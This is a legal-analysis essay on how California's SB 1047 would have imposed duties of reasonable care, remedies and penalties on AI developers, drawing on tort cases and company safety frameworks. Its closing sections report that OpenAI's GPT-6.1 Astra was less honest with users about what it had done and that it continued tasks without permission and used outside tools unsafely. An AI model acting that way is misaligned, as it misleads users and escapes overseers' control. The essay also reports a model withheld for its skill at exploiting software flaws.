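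Calvin presented this as a real change, but the bill's backers also argued that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law. Both can be right, because the new standard was easier to meet than the old one and close to what a court could already have required after an injury.

The practical difference was probably modest for the most dangerous models, because releasing a model without good grounds for confidence that it is safe will often be careless. The change would have helped most where experts disagreed in good faith and further testing could not have settled the question.

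### What the judge and the jury would have decided

In an ordinary California negligence case, the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care and sets the standard of care. The jury then decides whether the defendant met it, unless the evidence is so clear that reasonable people could not disagree. Under the cases collected by the Judicial Council of California, the judge assesses foreseeability by asking whether a kind of carelessness tends to cause a kind of harm, while the jury asks whether this particular defendant should have foreseen this particular injury.

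SB 1047 set out the developer's duty and the standard of care, so a judge would not have had to determine either. The judge would still have had to interpret words such as "appropriate" and decide which evidence to admit. Jurors would have had to decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done in the defendant's position.

The standard is objective. Choi explains that it would hold every AI developer to the knowledge of a reasonably prudent one, so ignorance of a common technique, such as switching off a model's refusals before testing it, would be no excuse. A reasonable developer would not have to adopt research not yet established in practice. But the largest AI companies do much of that research themselves, and a company that had invented a better safeguard could hardly have argued that it was too new for anyone to expect the company to use it.

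A judge, rather than a jury, might have decided whether a developer took reasonable care. California law generally gives the parties a right to a jury when the plaintiff seeks damages, but judges decide whether to grant injunctions. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the Supreme Court of California held that a judge alone decides government suits for injunctions and civil penalties under the state's unfair competition law. SB 1047 did not specify who would decide, so that could have depended on which remedies the Attorney General sought.

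Both sides would have relied on expert witnesses. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that judges and juries lack the technical knowledge to assess AI safety, and that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies they would be judging. SB 1047 would have eased these problems by giving the court evidence that existed before the dispute, including the developer's test records and the yearly audit reports. But the auditors would also have needed expertise, and the people who had it would often have worked in the same industry.

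### Industry custom

The leading case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather warnings that could have led them to head into port. Judge Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* formula, held the tug owners responsible even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. According to Kierans and colleagues, the decision rested on the low cost of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo.

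California follows the same approach. Under the state's standard jury instruction on custom, No. 413, jurors may consider what others in the field usually do, but following a custom does not excuse unreasonable conduct. Jurors should also consider whether the custom itself is reasonable.

Industry custom therefore works mostly as a minimum. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts usually treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but following them is not enough to avoid liability. If one large developer had not tested its models for help with cyberattacks when every other one did, a court would probably have treated that as strong evidence of negligence. The Attorney General could still have argued that developers should run such tests even if none of them did.

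Kierans and colleagues argue that frameworks such as NIST's can already influence negligence cases, even though no law requires companies to follow them. SB 1047 would have made this influence explicit by requiring developers to consider such guidance and courts to compare developers' protocols.

### Does the duty depend on a defective product?

Civil Code section 1714(a) sets a general duty of ordinary care, but a company that makes a product may owe only a narrower duty not to sell a defective one. If so, someone whose injury an AI model helped cause might have to prove that the model was defective, not just that its developer made a careless decision.

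The Supreme Court of California considered this limit in August 2026 in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban, 2026), a dispute over two HIV drugs made by Gilead Sciences. The plaintiffs alleged that the older drug, TDF, had injured their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that TDF was not defective, but claimed that Gilead had delayed a safer alternative, TAF, to protect its profits. Gilead denied this and argued that its early research had not shown TAF to be safer. That research included a two-week trial with 30 patients, 20 of whom took TAF.

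A lower court had let the negligence claim proceed. The Supreme Court rejected it, with one justice dissenting, but did not settle whether a manufacturer can ever owe a duty over a product without defects. Groban expressed "substantial doubt" that California law recognises such a duty for decisions about developing drugs. The court held that even if it did, there should be an exception here, because any harm depended on uncertain science and on decisions by people outside the company. The court also feared that such a duty would distort research priorities.

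*Gilead* could help AI companies in ordinary lawsuits, but how much is unclear. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. If it is, a plaintiff may be able to describe weak safeguards as a design defect. California's main test for such defects weighs the likelihood and severity of the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. This test overlaps heavily with reasonable care. *Gilead* would matter more if a plaintiff claimed that a company was too slow to finish a safer model while it sold an adequate one.

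The Gilead decision would have mattered less under SB 1047. Groban accepted that statutes can define what reasonable care requires in a particular setting, and the bill's duties did not depend on a defect. A developer might still have cited the decision to argue that early test results prove little, but that argument would have been weak in a dispute about a release. Gilead was deciding whether to keep developing a drug that was not yet on the market, whereas an AI developer with early evidence that its model is dangerous can run more tests before releasing it.

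### Misuse that a developer should have foreseen

People generally have no duty to protect others from third parties, but California makes an exception for defendants who have a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, such as a school's with its students. A related rule says people generally have no duty to rescue others, but the Judicial Council cites a case holding that this rule does not protect someone who put the victim in danger. A plaintiff could argue that a developer puts people in danger by releasing a model without adequate safeguards.

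Causation raises a similar problem. Under the modern approach that van der Merwe and colleagues describe, a third party's misuse relieves the defendant of liability only if it was unforeseeable. A developer would struggle to argue this, because many AI researchers have warned about serious misuse and the companies acknowledge the danger.

But courts do not always hold companies liable for harm they could have foreseen. Some have protected gun manufacturers from liability for shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad policy or too hard to administer. Victims of a 1993 mass shooting in San Francisco sued the company that made the gunman's weapons. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), relying on a statute that limited suits against gun makers. The legislature repealed that statute the following year.

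SB 1047's safeguard duty expressly covered misuse, so the parties would have argued about whether a careful tester would have known about the particular method of misuse, rather than whether the developer owed a duty.

Choi thinks a developer has a stronger claim that harm was unforeseeable when someone has retrained the model and its behaviour has changed substantially. He is less persuaded by the claim that the model's own unpredictable behaviour broke the chain of causation. He argues that a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls is likely to remain responsible if it should have foreseen the general kind of harm.

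California has since written part of that view into law. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, blame someone else or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A developer can therefore still argue that no careful tester would have predicted what the model did, and in many cases that argument will use most of the same evidence as the barred defense.

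### What courts have held so far

The first large group of negligence suits over general-purpose AI concerns people who harmed themselves or others after long conversations with chatbots. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs apply familiar claims, including negligence and strict products liability, to a new kind of harm. None of the suits involves anything close to a critical harm under SB 1047, but they are the best available evidence of how judges might approach a developer's duty of care.

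*Garcia v. Character Technologies* has produced the most important ruling. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case, including the negligence claim. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, stressed that claims could also proceed against the app's two founders and against Google, which had allegedly assisted Character.AI.

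The court assumed Garcia's allegations were true and decided only that the claims could go forward. It did not decide what reasonable care required or whether the company had taken it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury answered those questions. The court also applied Florida law, which a California court would not have had to follow.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their teenage son Adam died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes separate negligence claims for ChatGPT's design and for failing to warn users, and strict liability claims on the same two grounds. OpenAI replied that Adam's misuse of the platform had caused his actions, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025).

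No court is known to have ruled on the Raines' negligence claims. After a hearing in January, the California Superior Court (2026) grouped their case with other suits against OpenAI and paused legal challenges to the complaints. The group had twelve cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In one week in October, eight states and more private plaintiffs sued OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

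Two other disputes come closer to the misuse that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because someone other than the user was hurt. One concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case focuses on her death and a federal case on his, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal case to wait for the state one, but did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. The two cases could end differently, because a company might have known that its chatbot endangered vulnerable users without having reason to think that it endangered their families.

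In the other dispute, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises the company's response that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A ruling on that argument would show how one court treats foreseeability when a user attacks strangers. The argument would have helped a developer less under SB 1047, because the duty to install safeguards did not depend on knowing about a particular attacker.

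### Is negligence the right standard?

Legal scholars disagree about whether reasonable care suits AI. Ramakrishnan defends it, with qualifications. He values negligence because it takes public benefits into account and is general and flexible enough to cover all the uses of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. These models can act as speakers, tools and agents in many fields, and narrower doctrines fit only some of these uses.

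His defence depends on courts developing the law further. He proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for models whose behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to make money and it breaks into strangers' bank accounts. At present, the victims might have to identify the careless decision in the model's development that led to the theft. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, they could take the case to a jury without that evidence. SB 1047 had no such rule, but its requirements to keep records and give auditors access would have made the careless decision easier to find.

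Choi also favours negligence, partly because it directs attention to the people who build AI systems. He described SB 1047's duty of reasonable care as a step in that direction. But he suggests that AI developers might fit better under the standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers, who are negligent only if they depart from the accepted customs of their profession. When a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school is acceptable. This standard would leave room for experiments while AI methods change quickly, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices.

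Under that professional standard, a court applying section 22606(b) would have treated the comparison with other developers as nearly decisive, although the bill made it only one of four considerations. The standard makes sense for technical disagreements, such as which of two laboratory tests better measures how well a model answers questions about virology. It is much less suitable for deciding how much danger the public should accept. Patients agree to be treated by their doctors, but the people killed by a critical harm would not have agreed to the risk, and only a few competing companies would have set the custom.

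Andrew Selbst is more doubtful about negligence. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), he considers people, such as doctors, who use AI tools to make decisions. Negligence law requires them to foresee and guard against mistakes, but an AI system may make errors that its user can neither predict nor recognise. If a tool misreads one scan in ten thousand for reasons nobody understands, a doctor who trusts it may have acted reasonably, and the injured patient may get no compensation.

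This is a serious problem for users, but less so for SB 1047's duties, which applied to developers. A developer can measure how often a model fails, even if it cannot predict each failure, and then decide whether that rate is low enough for release. Selbst's concern is strongest for rare and unfamiliar behaviour that no test has revealed. In those cases, people could have died even though the developer had taken reasonable care.

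### Vagueness, hindsight and lax rivals

Critics could fairly say that SB 1047 would have left developers unsure exactly what to do. The reasonable care standard works best where people broadly agree on good practice, and Choi notes that decades of effort have failed to define "reasonable" software development. He sees some grounds for optimism about AI because a small group of developers uses fairly similar methods. The state's yearly guidance would have helped, but the bill did not require the first edition until 2027, a year after penalties would have become available.

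A rule written in 2024 that required specific tests might have been out of date within a year, and a developer could have obeyed it while ignoring newer dangers. A duty of reasonable care could have kept up with the technology, but only by being vague. That vagueness would have been easiest to accept in clear cases, such as a developer that ignored its own alarming test results, and hardest where careful experts disagreed.

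Hindsight makes a vague standard riskier for defendants. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologists Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged the question in advance thought the flood was too unlikely to justify the cost of precautions. Most of those who were told the flood had happened considered the decision not to take precautions negligent. Warning them about hindsight made no significant difference.

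A trial after a catastrophe would have put jurors in the same position as the second group, with far more at stake. California law tries to correct for this. Groban wrote that foreseeability depends on what the defendant could have known at the time, because almost any harm looks foreseeable afterwards. The experiment suggests that this rule may not be enough. SB 1047's records would have protected a careful developer better, because they would have shown what its staff tested and concluded before anyone knew the outcome.

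The remaining objection is that comparing a few companies to each other lets them all be lax together. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that competition can spread bad habits, because one company's carelessness gives its rivals less reason to be careful. If every large developer had cut its testing from two months to two weeks, each could have described its protocol as "comparable" to the others'.

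Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following an industry's usual practice does not prove that a company took reasonable care. The bill kept this rule by letting a court compare a developer's safety protocol with those of other developers without treating the comparison as conclusive. A court could also have looked outside the AI industry. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where software developers have to document their work in detail so that regulators can audit it. One unusually careful AI company could also have made the others' protocols look inferior, which the court would have taken into account. That would have put pressure on the less careful companies, provided that the careful one published enough of its protocol for anyone to compare.

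In practice, it is harder to prove that a whole industry is careless than that one company has fallen behind. In The T.J. Hooper, Judge Learned Hand could point to a cheap radio that any tug owner could have bought. The Attorney General would have had to identify a similarly concrete precaution and offer evidence that it worked and that developers could have afforded it. Precautions like that existed for some dangers, such as weak filters, but for others the only one available would have been to delay or cancel the release.

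## When could the Attorney General sue, and what would a breach have cost?

Section 22606(a) let California's Attorney General bring a civil action for any violation of the bill, but the conditions differed by remedy. The table covers breaches of the assessment duty and the release ban.

| Remedy | When the state could have obtained it |
|---|---|
| Civil penalty | The violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or was an imminent risk or threat to public safety; only for violations from 1 January 2026 |
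| Injunction or declaration | Any violation |
| Monetary damages | Any violation, though there must be a loss to compensate |
| Punitive damages | Oppression, fraud or malice, under Civil Code section 3294(a) |
| Attorney's fees, costs and other relief | No stated condition |

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A declaration is a ruling on what the law requires, and the Attorney General might have sought one to settle whether internal deployment triggered the assessment duty. Had SB 1047 been signed in September 2024, it would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2025, and for the first year the state could have sought an injunction but no penalty.

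### Could the state have stopped a release before any harm?

Many accounts of the August 2024 amendments suggest that the Attorney General could not sue before harm occurred. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but could ask a company to stop a dangerous operation. Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, quoted a similar summary by the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047*, likened the amended bill to holding an oil company accountable for careless drilling only after a spill. According to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, even an injunction was available only after an event.

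The final text does not support these accounts. It requires harm or imminent risk only for civil penalties, not for injunctions. In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic warned that the Attorney General could still enforce the whole bill by injunction before any harm occurred, and considered this a possible route to overreach.

The bill's history supports the same reading. Under the 3 July version, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, the state could have collected a penalty for any violation from 2026, but a court could have granted an injunction only if the model had caused harm or was an imminent risk to public safety. In August the legislature moved this condition from injunctions to penalties. A court would have been reluctant to restore a limit on injunctions that lawmakers had just removed. The mistaken accounts probably treated the limit on penalties as a limit on lawsuits.

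The Attorney General would still have had to persuade a judge to grant an injunction. Calvin wrote that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and Zvi also thought they would be hard to get. The state may have had an easier time than they suggest, at least with preliminary injunctions, which last while a case continues. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the Supreme Court of California held that if a law expressly provides for injunctions and a government body shows that it will probably win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that it faces grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs the harm to each side. A developer about to lose months of sales might have tried to show this.

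Before a model caused any harm, the assessment duty would have been easier to enforce than the release ban. If a company had run no tests, the Attorney General could have pointed to the missing records, and a judge could have ordered the company to test the model before releasing it. To enforce the release ban, the state would have had to prove that a model nobody had yet misused posed an unreasonable risk, probably against testimony from the developer's own experts.

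The state would also have had to learn of the danger in time. A developer would have had up to 30 days after it began using or releasing a model to submit its first statement of compliance. Until then, the Attorney General would have relied mainly on the published safety protocol, incident reports and employees, whom the bill protected if they came forward. An injunction issued even a day after the release of an open-weight model would have been almost useless, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

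The July version expressly allowed courts to order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model. The August amendments removed those words, but a judge could still have ordered a company to withdraw a model. It is less clear whether a judge could have ordered deletion, though the clause on other appropriate relief might have allowed it. In July, Anthropic had called deletion an extreme remedy and proposed keeping a few copies under high security instead.

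Anthropic objected more broadly that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. If a law can be enforced before harm occurs, a company could be sued over ambiguities like these. Judges therefore have good reason to be cautious where experts disagree, but this risk only weakly justifies tolerating a developer that has not tested its model at all.

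### What harm would have led to a penalty?

The harm could have been far smaller than a critical harm. Any death, injury, theft or property damage would have been enough, with no minimum amount. Zvi's short summary limits fines to violations that cause or materially enable critical harm, but his longer commentary quotes the broader condition. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) likewise describes the condition as actual harm or an imminent threat.

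Suppose a developer releases a model without assessing whether it can carry out cyberattacks, and a gang uses it to steal $2 million from a hospital. The state could have sought a penalty if the violation caused the theft. To prove that, the state would have had to show that an assessment would probably have revealed the danger and led the developer to block it. Other violations, such as incomplete records or a late statement, would rarely have harmed anyone.

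The penalty clause also omits the words "materially enabled". The developer could therefore have argued that the gang, not the missing assessment, caused the theft. The Attorney General could have replied that the law can recognize several causes of one harm, and that a duty to guard against criminals would mean little if every crime excused the developer.

The bill did not define "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Publishing the weights of a model known to help amateurs make nerve gas would probably have qualified, but a late audit probably would not have.

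### How large were the penalties?

For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation. That cost was based on average cloud prices at the time of training and excluded salaries and data.

| Cost of training compute | First violation, at most | Later violation, at most | As a share of a $500 million harm |
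|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | 2% and 6% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | 20% and 60% |

The bill did not explain how to count violations. A developer that released a dangerous model without an assessment or any safeguards might have committed one violation or three. If a court had counted three and treated the second and third as "subsequent", the maximum penalty would have been 70% of the computing cost, or $70 million for a model that took $100 million of computing. The developer could have argued that "subsequent" means a separate, later event.

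It is also unclear which costs to count for a fine-tuned model. If a company spent $12 million fine-tuning a model that had cost $100 million to train, 10% could have meant $1.2 million or $11.2 million.

*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) criticised basing the maximum penalty on training costs, which are easy to calculate but may have little to do with risk. The maximum penalty for a $100 million model with expert knowledge of pathogens would have been a tenth of that for a $1 billion model that was good only at writing software.

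Penalties of this size might not have deterred a company in a hurry. If a developer expected to earn an extra $200 million by skipping three months of tests, and put the chance of a $10 million penalty at one in four, its expected penalty would be only $2.5 million.

Damages could have far exceeded the penalty. If a violation had caused $500 million in losses, the state could have sought that amount as well as the penalty. The final text sent penalties to a state law enforcement fund but did not specify who would receive damages. An earlier version referred to damages for "persons aggrieved", but the final text dropped that phrase.

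Punitive damages would have required clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. An honest mistake would not have been enough, but hiding alarming test results might have been. A court could also have made affiliated companies pay if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would have obstructed recovery.

### Could injured people have sued?

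The bill gave members of the public no right to sue over a failed assessment. It let employees seek injunctions over violations of the whistleblower rules, but otherwise left enforcement to the Attorney General. California courts allow private suits under a statute only if the legislature intended them, as the state Supreme Court explained in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010).

Victims would have kept any existing claims, and the state would have kept its other powers. Under section 22608, the bill's duties added to those in other laws and did not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law".

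The most useful existing claim would have been ordinary negligence, and a violation of SB 1047 might have made it easier to prove. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant failed to take due care if four conditions are met:

- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
- the violation caused death or injury to a person or property;
- the harm was of the kind the law was designed to prevent;
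- the victim was one of the people the law was meant to protect.

Lawyers call this *negligence per se*. In California it is a presumption that supports a negligence claim, not a separate right to sue. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that they acted as a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have.

Section 22608 would probably have let victims use this presumption. The legislature had blocked such indirect uses of a statute before. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 bars people from basing private suits under other laws on most of its provisions, but SB 1047 had no similar clause.

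Suppose a developer releases a model without assessing it, and a criminal uses it to poison a city's water supply, killing hundreds of people. The violation is easy to prove, and the legislature plainly meant to protect such victims from such harm. The families would still have to show that the missing assessment caused the deaths. If the best available tests would have found nothing, the developer would have released the model anyway and the people would still have died.

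In the earlier hospital example, the developer could also argue that the legislature designed the assessment duty to prevent critical harms, not a $2 million theft. The hospital could reply that the penalty clause covers any harm to property, but the developer probably has the better argument because the assessment duty mentions only critical harm.

The presumption would have helped a victim little where the duty was itself one of reasonable care, such as the safeguard duty, because proving a breach would already have required proving carelessness. It would have helped more with definite duties, such as assessing the model, recording the tests and following the protocol. If a court had read the release ban as covering even risks that a careful developer could not have found, a victim could have relied on a violation of the ban too. But the developer could then have rebutted the presumption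 by showing that it had been careful.

### Should careful developers have to pay as well?

In May 2024, Weil criticized an earlier version of the bill mainly because it made developers liable only for failing to take precautions. If a company took every known precaution and still caused a disaster, the state would have found it extremely hard to prove that the company's safety plan was inadequate, because no one had thought of a better one. Weil wanted companies to focus on making their systems safe rather than on avoiding provable violations.

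The release bar addressed part of this criticism, but only where the remaining risk was unreasonable. Suppose a developer releases a very useful model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, and a court considers that risk reasonable. If the disaster happens, the developer has not violated the release bar, and the victims may have to bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay.

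Weil would extend the existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a later edition of the summary of American tort law, strict liability applies to an activity that is not in common usage and that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. He thought training a model with more than 10^26 operations was clearly uncommon, but accepted that courts might be reluctant to treat software development as abnormally dangerous.

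Strict liability has less effect on disasters that would bankrupt the company. For these, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The company would compensate them and also pay for the risk that a similar system might have caused a much larger disaster.

Using punitive damages for near misses to make companies bear the cost of a catastrophe works only if near misses are common. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion per case. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can make companies bear the cost of a catastrophe of up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses, the limit is $100 billion. SB 1047 allowed punitive damages but gave courts no guidance on using them this way.

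The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful releases. Zvi preferred reasonable care partly because it balances costs against benefits. Weil answers that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. If a model does more good than harm, its developer should be able to charge customers enough to cover the liability. If the expected harm is nearly as large as the benefits, society should want the developer to hesitate.

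Weil's answer assumes that developers can collect most of the value they create. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion in benefits and, even with reasonable care, $200 million in expected harm. Its developer would earn only $100 million, because most of the benefits would go to people who pay nothing. Releasing the model would leave society $800 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $100 million and would not release it. This problem would be worst for developers of open-weight models, because they cannot charge for each download.

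The objection is weaker for catastrophes large enough to bankrupt a company, because strict liability does less to discourage releases that risk them. Partly for that reason, Weil also wanted developers of potentially hazardous models to carry liability insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. A reckless company would then have had to convince an insurer before releasing its model. The legislature did not add an insurance requirement to SB 1047.

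## How would AI companies have applied the duties to their own release decisions?

Under SB 1047, developers would have made the first judgement about every release. No company ever made that judgement under the bill, but in 2024 several told California's lawmakers how they expected the bill to work. They have since made many similar decisions under their own safety policies. Those decisions show how companies weigh a model's dangers, but not how they would have interpreted this law.

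### What the companies expected in 2024

Anthropic gave the most detailed account in its July 2024 letter. It wrote that the bill's safety and security protocols resembled policies that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. It said it had applied its own policy to two major product launches and found the work a reasonable burden for a company that could spend more than $100 million training a model.

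Anthropic also accepted the principle behind the duties. It argued that courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent this. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them.

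Anthropic objected to enforcement before harm had occurred. It also said that developers could not describe every test in reproducible detail before a training run lasting months, and that the draft might stop outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. The August amendments largely dealt with both practical problems. They also made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care, as Anthropic had proposed, but kept the category of "other grave harms", which Anthropic had called vague.

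On 21 August, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could feasibly comply. The first benefit it listed was honesty, because some companies had no safety protocol and nothing prevented the others from making misleading statements about theirs or about their test results. Anthropic also expected the bill to encourage research into reducing risk, because courts would consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding liability. It worried about audits, injunctions before harm occurred, short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower rules that people could abuse. It thought these burdens would be manageable if state officials applied the law judiciously.

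The letters are good evidence that a large developer could have carried out the assessment duty. They are weaker evidence about the release ban, because Anthropic did not discuss what it would do with a finished model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter sent the same day. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. But it supported the aim of deploying these models safely and did not object to assessing them before release. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision. This was a slight exaggeration, because OpenAI did object to enforcement by state agencies.

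Meta thought the testing duties were unworkable. In a June 2024 letter quoted by the Washington Examiner, it said no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill called for. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported Google's broader complaint that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

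Meta was right that the tests were immature, but it was writing about a draft that required tests sufficient to give "reasonable assurance". The final bill required reasonable care, which a developer can take without an agreed benchmark. In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce still complained that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees", though the text no longer did. Its complaint that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability" had some basis, because the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk did not mention care.

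### How company safety frameworks work

A company safety framework is a written policy on dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a model, the company tests it for those capabilities and compares the results with thresholds in the policy. If the model reaches a threshold, the company must add specified safeguards or hold the model back. A named person or group decides whether to release the model, and the company usually publishes a *system card*, which describes the model, its tests and the results.

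OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. The April 2025 version has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

Each part of such a framework has a rough counterpart in SB 1047.

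| Part of a framework | Closest duty in the bill | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Assess whether the model is reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm | The company chooses its thresholds; the legislature defined critical harm |
| Required safeguards | Take reasonable care over appropriate safeguards | A court could have found the company's list inadequate |
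| Named decision-maker | Put senior staff in charge of compliance; have a senior officer sign a yearly statement | The bill also barred some releases, whoever approved them |
| System card | Record tests in enough detail for others to replicate them | A system card is public but usually less detailed |

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's assessments as broadly in line with procedures developers already claimed to follow. But a company that fully followed its own framework could still have broken the law. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage to a power grid would fall well short of that amount, but it would have been a critical harm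 under SB 1047.

In May 2026, OpenAI dealt with this kind of mismatch by publishing a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). In it, the company notes that its older policy may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal computing thresholds. Companies would probably have responded to SB 1047 in much the same way, by writing a legal protocol that borrowed from their internal policies.

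AI companies would also have had to change how they treated internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different protections for each stage of a model's use. Models stay in isolated environments during research, OpenAI tests and monitors their behaviour during internal deployment, and protections against misuse at scale come with external deployment. This sensibly matches safeguards to exposure, but SB 1047 would probably have required the full assessment before internal deployment.

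A framework is only useful if the company follows it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, alleged that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He told the news outlet CalMatters, in remarks The Markup published, that the company should not be trusted to follow its own procedures when money and reputation were at stake. Under SB 1047, departing from the written protocol for a covered model could have violated state law.

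### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Its tests had shown that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, including large technology companies and others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before criminals found them.

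Under SB 1047, Anthropic would almost certainly have had to conclude that its model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A model that writes a working attack on a power company's software gives at least "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The exclusion for public information would not have applied to flaws that nobody had yet discovered.

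Restricting access reduced the risk but did not remove it. An employee of a partner could misuse the model, or a criminal could steal a partner's login. The model could also damage the systems it was examining. Even when the partners found a flaw first, they needed time to patch it and persuade their customers to install the patch.

Anthropic would probably still have met its duties under (b). Choosing who could use the model and running it on its own servers are strong safeguards, and server logs would have helped investigators trace an attack. Anthropic would also have needed records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests.

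The ban on release would also have applied, since the partners used the model in their own businesses. Anthropic would have had a good defence, because the partners were using the model to prevent the harm that made it dangerous, and their software protected many people who had no access to the model.

An unrestricted release in the same month would have been much harder to justify, because the restricted programme offered much of the defensive benefit with far fewer opportunities for misuse. Some defenders lost out, such as a small hospital that wrote its own software and could not join. But Anthropic could have admitted more defenders gradually without giving every criminal access on the first day.

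### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release after internal tests (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

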